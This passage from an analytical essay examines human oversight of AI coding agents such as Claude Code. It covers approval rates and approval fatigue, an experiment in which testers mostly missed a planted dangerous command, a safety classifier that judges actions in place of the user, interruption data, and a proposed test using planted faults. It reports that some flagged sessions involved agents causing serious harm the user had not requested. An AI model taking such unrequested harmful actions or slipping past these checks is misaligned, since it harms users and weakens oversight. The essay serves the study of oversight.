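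The four engineers were most engaged during planning, when three of them read the conversation with the agent closely. Once the agent began producing code and running tools, two looked away from the screen. Another engineer's reaction to the output became the paper's title. At the end, they mostly checked whether the Excel file was right, not how the code had produced it. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

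Four people are too few to estimate how common this is. Even if half of all engineers could answer the question about functions, four chosen at random would all fail one time in 16. The question is also a weak test of oversight, since someone can check a spreadsheet carefully without counting functions. One engineer noticed inconsistencies in the output and kept sending the agent back until it fixed them.

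Catalan and colleagues blame the volume of text and suggest flowcharts, graphs and voice, but they didn't test any of these, and the engineers had no other display for comparison. The engineers also worked on an assigned task with a moderator in the room. People at their own desks may pay less attention, or more if they have to keep working with the code.

### What a high approval rate leaves open

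Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that approving so many prompts leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Guidance on managing agents now repeats this concern, partly on the basis of Anthropic's data.

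The approval rate alone can't show that people are fatigued. Suppose two people each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 30 are harmful. If one rejects exactly those 30 and the other rejects 30 at random, both approve 97 per cent.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected (of 30) | 30 | 1 |
| Harmless requests rejected (of 970) | 0 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

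People could produce the same approval rate with perfect judgement or with none. The rate also doesn't show whether their trust was well placed, which depends on how many of the approved requests deserved approval.

The figure also leaves out actions for which people had turned off permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of these people may have stopped checking, while others may have decided to check the finished code instead, as the developers in the interviews did.

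Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more carefully. That interpretation fits both the interviews and the spreadsheet study. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A developer might reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, while few people would object to an agent listing a folder.

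Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes much closer to measuring attention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

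The fall is consistent with fatigue, but people who click quickly may get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. The testers were also not protecting their own code, and they might have looked harder at a command that could delete their own work.

In the approval-prompt experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description rejected 45 per cent of unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers rejected. Half of the requests in the Hossain experiment were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among many routine ones. The tasks and people also differed, but the gap is consistent with the idea that experiments with frequent faults overstate how alert people are at work.

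Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a program called a classifier, rather than the user, judges whether each action is safe or risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so they would have added very little as a second check. Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and it was defending a change to its own product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

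### More freedom and more interruptions

In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to around 9 per cent.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the change less weight, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit a rise of four interruptions per 100 turns.

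The rise has other possible explanations. People who have turned off the prompts can't object by refusing one, so they have to interrupt instead. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and that the product's default settings steer new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough help. If the mix is the same at every level of experience, interruptions to correct or inform the agent rise with experience from about 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns. Experienced users could be noticing more, or there could be more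 to correct.

A fall in interventions is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff averaged 5.4 interventions per session in August and 3.3 in December, but the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check from outside Anthropic. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an earlier release of this collection.) In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They also objected after about 46 per cent of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A model classified these objections, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that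 people do not simply accept whatever an agent does.

The two sources' findings differ on how often the agent asks for clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. In the open-source sessions, the agent asked in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Those sessions come from early adopters who publish their logs, and their work may differ from that of most users.

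Counting objections also misses the problems that people don't notice. In 41 per cent of the open-source sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that the developer kept. Developers objected about as often in these sessions as in others, but the code introduced 0.47 possible security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. This suggests that people can object often and still let flaws through. It doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, because an automatic scanner counted the flaws and the projects may have differed in other ways.

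Developers also kept more of the agent's code in these sessions (65 per cent) than when they shared the writing with it (56 per cent). Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. Approval rates are ambiguous in the same way, because a log records what people accepted but not whether they understood it.

### The missing comparison between teams

No published field study seems to compare teams that have a control room with similar teams that don't. The closest is Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval, but auto mode changes who checks each action, not what people can see. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). This measures output rather than understanding, and busy teams may have adopted auto mode sooner, which could explain part of the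 difference.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, and six in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are

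6 ÷ 95 ≈ 6.3 per cent and 6 ÷ 250 = 2.4 per cent,

although both modes are equally harmful. Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions of each kind it started with to rule this out.

A company could run a better test with the method from Anthropic's own experiment, which changed the text of a prompt without ever running the dangerous command. With its employees' consent, the company could plant a few such prompts in ordinary work over several weeks, along with finished runs that contain known errors. It would choose at random which teams got the control room first, then compare how many planted faults each group caught, how much good work it rejected and how long it took to act. If the control room made no difference, a record of who opened it would help the company tell whether the display was poor or nobody had looked at it.
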